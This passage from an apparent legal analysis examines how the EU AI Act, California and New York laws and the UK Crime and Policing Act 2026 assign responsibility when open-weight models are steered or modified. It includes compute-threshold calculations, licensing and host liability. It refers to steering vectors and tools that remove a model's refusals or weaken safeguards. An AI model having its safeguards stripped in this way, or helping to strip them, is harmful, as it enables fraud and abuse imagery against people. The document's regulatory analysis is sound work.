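| Company selling the chatbot | Provider of an AI system | Notice that customers are dealing with an AI, and marking of synthetic content |
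| Customer | None, if the use is private | Nothing under the Act, but criminal law applies |

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a developer must also keep technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on the model. A developer that releases the model under a free and open-source licence is exempt from both duties, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer of a model with systemic risk must also test it, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the model against theft.

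Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025, which include many of the older open-weight models that people steer.

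The company must tell customers that they are dealing with an AI, but it does not have to tell them that the model is steered. Steering the chatbot to manipulate them would risk a larger penalty. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists manipulative and deceptive techniques among the Act's banned practices, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. But the ban applies only to manipulation that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. Secretly promoting a brand of running shoes, as in the earlier example, probably would not qualify.

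Stricter rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit checks, start in December 2027. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, explains that anyone whose change turns a system into a high-risk one may become its provider. If the company adapted its chatbot to rank job applicants, it would take on a provider's duties because of the new purpose, whether it made the change by steering, fine-tuning or prompting.

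Under the European Union's AI Act, suppliers of components for high-risk systems must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, exempts anyone who offers the public a tool or component under a free and open-source licence, as long as it is not itself a general-purpose model. A steering library or vector file released under such a licence would fit that description.

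The Commission's guidelines concern only the AI Act, while separate liability rules determine who must compensate the pensioners. The host's position also depends partly on the EU's Digital Services Act. Under that act, a host's responsibility depends on whether it knows that it is storing something illegal, and a model does not become illegal under the AI Act merely because it has stopped refusing requests.

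### When a modifier becomes a provider

*Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), by the law firm Orrick, points out that the AI Act leaves open who has to comply after someone modifies a general-purpose model. According to the Commission, the modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification took more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

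The Commission chose this test for practical reasons. Computation is fairly easy to estimate, and without some threshold a hobbyist who adapted a small model might need a copyright policy and a legal representative in Europe. A modification on this scale has probably also used a lot of new data, which regulators may want to know about. The Commission accepted in 2025 that few modifications would reach the threshold, and said it might change its approach as people used more computation to modify models. In its FAQ, the Commission repeats the one-third figure and confirms that most fine-tuning falls below it.

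Steering falls much further outside. Making a vector from 250 pairs of texts, each about 40 tokens long, means running 20,000 tokens through the model. Each token takes about two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition:

2 × 70 billion × 20,000 = 2.8 × 10^15 operations

If the developer used 10^25 operations to train the model, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10^24. The vector takes a little under a billionth of this amount. Fine-tuning takes about six operations per weight for each token, according to the formula in the guidelines, because the software also has to work out how to adjust the weights. It still comes nowhere near the threshold:

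| Change to the 70-billion-weight model | Operations | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Making a steering vector from 20,000 tokens | 2.8 × 10^15 | About a billionth |
| Fine-tuning on 10 million tokens | 4.2 × 10^18 | About a millionth |
| A modification exactly at the threshold | 3.3 × 10^24 | All of it |

At the chip speed and efficiency the Commission assumes in one of its worked examples, a single chip could make the vector in about six seconds. The same chip would need more than 200 years to reach the threshold.

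Modifiers often cannot find out or estimate how much computation the original training took. They can then use a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold is about 12 million times the computation the vector needs. For models without systemic risk, the Commission also counts only computation that directly contributes to updating the weights. A vector distributed as a separate file updates no weights, so the computation that counts is arguably zero.

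A threshold based on computation therefore doesn't cover steering at all, and it misses some retraining meant to make a model more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues used about 1.2 × 10^19 operations to retrain their filtered models as a test, less than 1/2,000 of the lower figure.

A regulator could still argue that somebody who steers a model has become its provider. The computation test is only indicative, the guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means. Removing refusals from a very capable model might well change its systemic risk significantly, even if it took very little computation.

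This argument has weaknesses. Steering adds little knowledge or skill, so it is hard to describe as a change in a model's generality or capabilities. The remaining ground is systemic risk, which the Act associates only with the most advanced models. The FAQ also presents the one-third threshold almost as a fixed rule, so a modifier who had relied on it would have a good defense against a proposed fine.

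The Commission justifies the threshold partly by saying that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee how modifications this large will change a model's systemic risk. This implies that the developer should foresee the effects of smaller modifications, including steering, and allow for them in its risk assessment. On that reading, much of the responsibility for a steered version of a systemic-risk model stays with the original developer, who may never learn that the version exists.

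Control of the weights may be an important factor when the Commission decides who has modified a model. In hosted steering, a developer that lets customers apply steering vectors on its own machines might therefore count as the modifier, even though a customer supplied the vector.

A modifier who crossed the threshold would have fairly limited duties for an ordinary model. The documentation would cover only the modification, and the copyright policy and training summary would cover only the new data. People who publish steering vectors could manage these duties, but regulators would need to base the threshold on how a modification changes the model's behaviour.

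### The position in the United States

California's main law on advanced AI, *SB 53* (2025), also sets a computation threshold. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that this total includes later fine-tuning and other modifications. The model in the fraud case took about a tenth of that computation, so it falls below the threshold.

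The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a frontier developer must publish a transparency report before it gives others a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. A developer that steered its own frontier model before release might have to report the change if it was substantial. But the duty falls on the developer that trained the model, so an outsider who adds a vector to it does not have to publish a report.

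SB 53 is also about much larger harms than the fraud in this case. The catastrophic risks it addresses include contributing to 50 or more deaths or serious injuries, causing at least $1 billion in damage, and giving expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction. They also include a model committing crimes without meaningful human involvement, but here a human used the chatbot to commit the crime.

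An older California law may come closer to covering the person who steered the model. According to the legislature's summary in SB 53, a developer must post documentation about a generative AI system's training data when it makes the system, or a substantial modification of it, available to Californians. If steering counted as a substantial modification, somebody might have to describe the 250 pairs of texts used to make the vector. The documentation would not have to state how often the model still refused harmful requests, which is what a buyer would most need to know.

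An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, contained a broader definition. An analysis by the California Assembly describes a threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuned models, about ten billion times what the steering vector takes. But the bill separately defined "post-training modification" as changing a model's capabilities by any means. That definition does not depend on computation and could cover some steering, though a lawyer could argue that removing refusals changes a model's willingness and not its capabilities.

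New York's RAISE Act also targets developers of frontier models rather than people who modify them with a few seconds of computation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that liability in the version proposed in 2025 was narrower than in California because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The federal executive order of June 2026 relies on voluntary review, so a developer can decline without breaching a duty, and the person who steered the model has nothing to submit for review.

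### Laws against tools made for a harmful purpose

Some newer laws apply to tools regardless of how much computation went into them. Section 99 of the United Kingdom's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, makes it a crime to make, adapt or supply a "thing" for use as a generator of fake intimate images of real people. A thing can be a program, a service or any information in electronic form, so even an 8 KB vector file could qualify. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

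The test is whether a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think the maker had made or supplied the tool for that use. The maker's own description does not settle the question. A file called "Test model" could still be illegal if its maker advertised it elsewhere as a way to undress people in photographs. Makers have a defence if they prove they took all reasonable steps to stop people using the tool to create such images without consent.

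Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* creates a similar offence for tools that generate child sexual abuse images. The offence also covers possession and carries a maximum sentence of five years. As of August 2026, the section was not yet in force.

According to the government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, the section 72 offence was needed because abuse images were already illegal, but models optimised to produce them were not. Offenders train ordinary models on abuse images, sometimes of a particular child, and sell the resulting models to each other. The government says the offence targets these offenders and will not criminalise AI developers whose models they misuse. Ministers can authorise organisations to possess the optimised models for purposes such as testing.

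If the steered model in the five-party case had been an image model adapted for one of these purposes, the law would treat the parties very differently. The person who adapted it would be the main offender. The company would also commit an offence by supplying it, but would have a defence under section 72 if it proved that it neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the model was. The host would commit no offence if it did not know what the file was at the time of upload and removed it promptly after finding out. The original developer would probably not be liable.

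The EU has added a comparable ban to the AI Act. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps*. It prohibits putting a system on the market if its intended purpose is to generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. It also prohibits systems that lack adequate safeguards if such images are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works. People or companies using a system break the ban only if their purpose is to make such material.

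The ban covers AI systems, and a steering vector file or a bare set of weights may not count as a system until someone builds it into an application. British law avoids this difficulty by defining "thing" broadly.

The other uncertainty is when developers are responsible. The rule on foreseeable results applies only where producing the images does not require "significant technical modification". If adding a ready-made vector is too easy to count as significant, a developer may have to show that its safeguards are adequate even against steering. If it does count, responsibility shifts largely from the developer to whoever made the modification. Under the amendment, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the system was released, including whether it was released as open source, which may help a developer who cannot update copies that other people have already downloaded.

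### How different rules would treat a general steering library

These laws combine three tests for responsibility: a tool's purpose, its user's intent, and its effect. The tests can give different results for the same file. The table compares a general library that can steer any open-weight model towards any trait, a vector made to produce illegal images, and the earlier customer-service vector, which made a chatbot more helpful but weakened its safeguards.

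| Basis of the rule | General steering library | Vector made for illegal images | Customer-service vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool's purpose | Legal | Illegal to make or share | Legal |
| The user's intent | Legal; a user who commits fraud is liable | Illegal only when someone means to make the images | Legal, unless the company meant to help criminals |
| The effect | Nothing to measure until someone picks a model and a trait | Illegal if it works | Possibly illegal, because it weakens safeguards |

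A rule based on a tool's purpose burdens library authors least. It works well when the tool has one use and the result is already a crime. It works less well for a program like Heretic, because lawmakers would have to decide whether a model that does not refuse requests is harmful in itself. The British and European bans on image generators do not settle that question for text models.

Rules based on intent leave every tool legal and punish people who use them for fraud. These rules are the closest to leaving steering open, and they protect researchers well. But they apply only once somebody can prove what the user meant to do, which is difficult when the model runs on a private machine. They also don't cover a company that accidentally weakens its chatbot's safeguards.

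Rules based on effect can deal with accidents, because a regulator can test how a finished chatbot responds to harmful requests. They work poorly for a library, because almost any harmful use of a general tool is foreseeable in some sense. A broad rule could make the author of a steering library responsible for everything its users did, and it would also cover ordinary fine-tuning software. The European ban limits this risk because it depends on whether the system has adequate safeguards, but the author of an open-source library could not reliably meet that condition, since users can delete any safeguard the author adds.

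### What a licence can add

A developer can use the licence that comes with a model's weights to forbid users from removing the safeguards or using the model for fraud. If someone who modifies the model breaks these terms, the developer may have a claim against them. Victims of the fraud are not parties to the licence, so they would have to rely on other law.

The EU's AI Act gives some developers a reason to leave such terms out. To count as free and open-source under the Act, a licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission accepts almost no restrictions on use beyond requirements to credit the developer and to share modified versions on similar terms. A developer that forbids harmful uses can therefore lose its exemption from the documentation duties. Adding an acceptable use policy to the Apache licence, as Chae and colleagues propose, could have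 this result. Developers of models with systemic risk do not have this reason to omit the terms, because the exemption does not apply to them.

The Commission allows a developer to verify who downloads an open-source model, as long as the checks do not unfairly discriminate, for example by country of origin. A mild form of managed access is therefore compatible with the exemption.

Clear terms can also protect the provider of an AI system. If another company turns the system into a high-risk one, the original provider normally has to supply documentation and technical help, unless it clearly specified in advance that nobody may change the system in that way.
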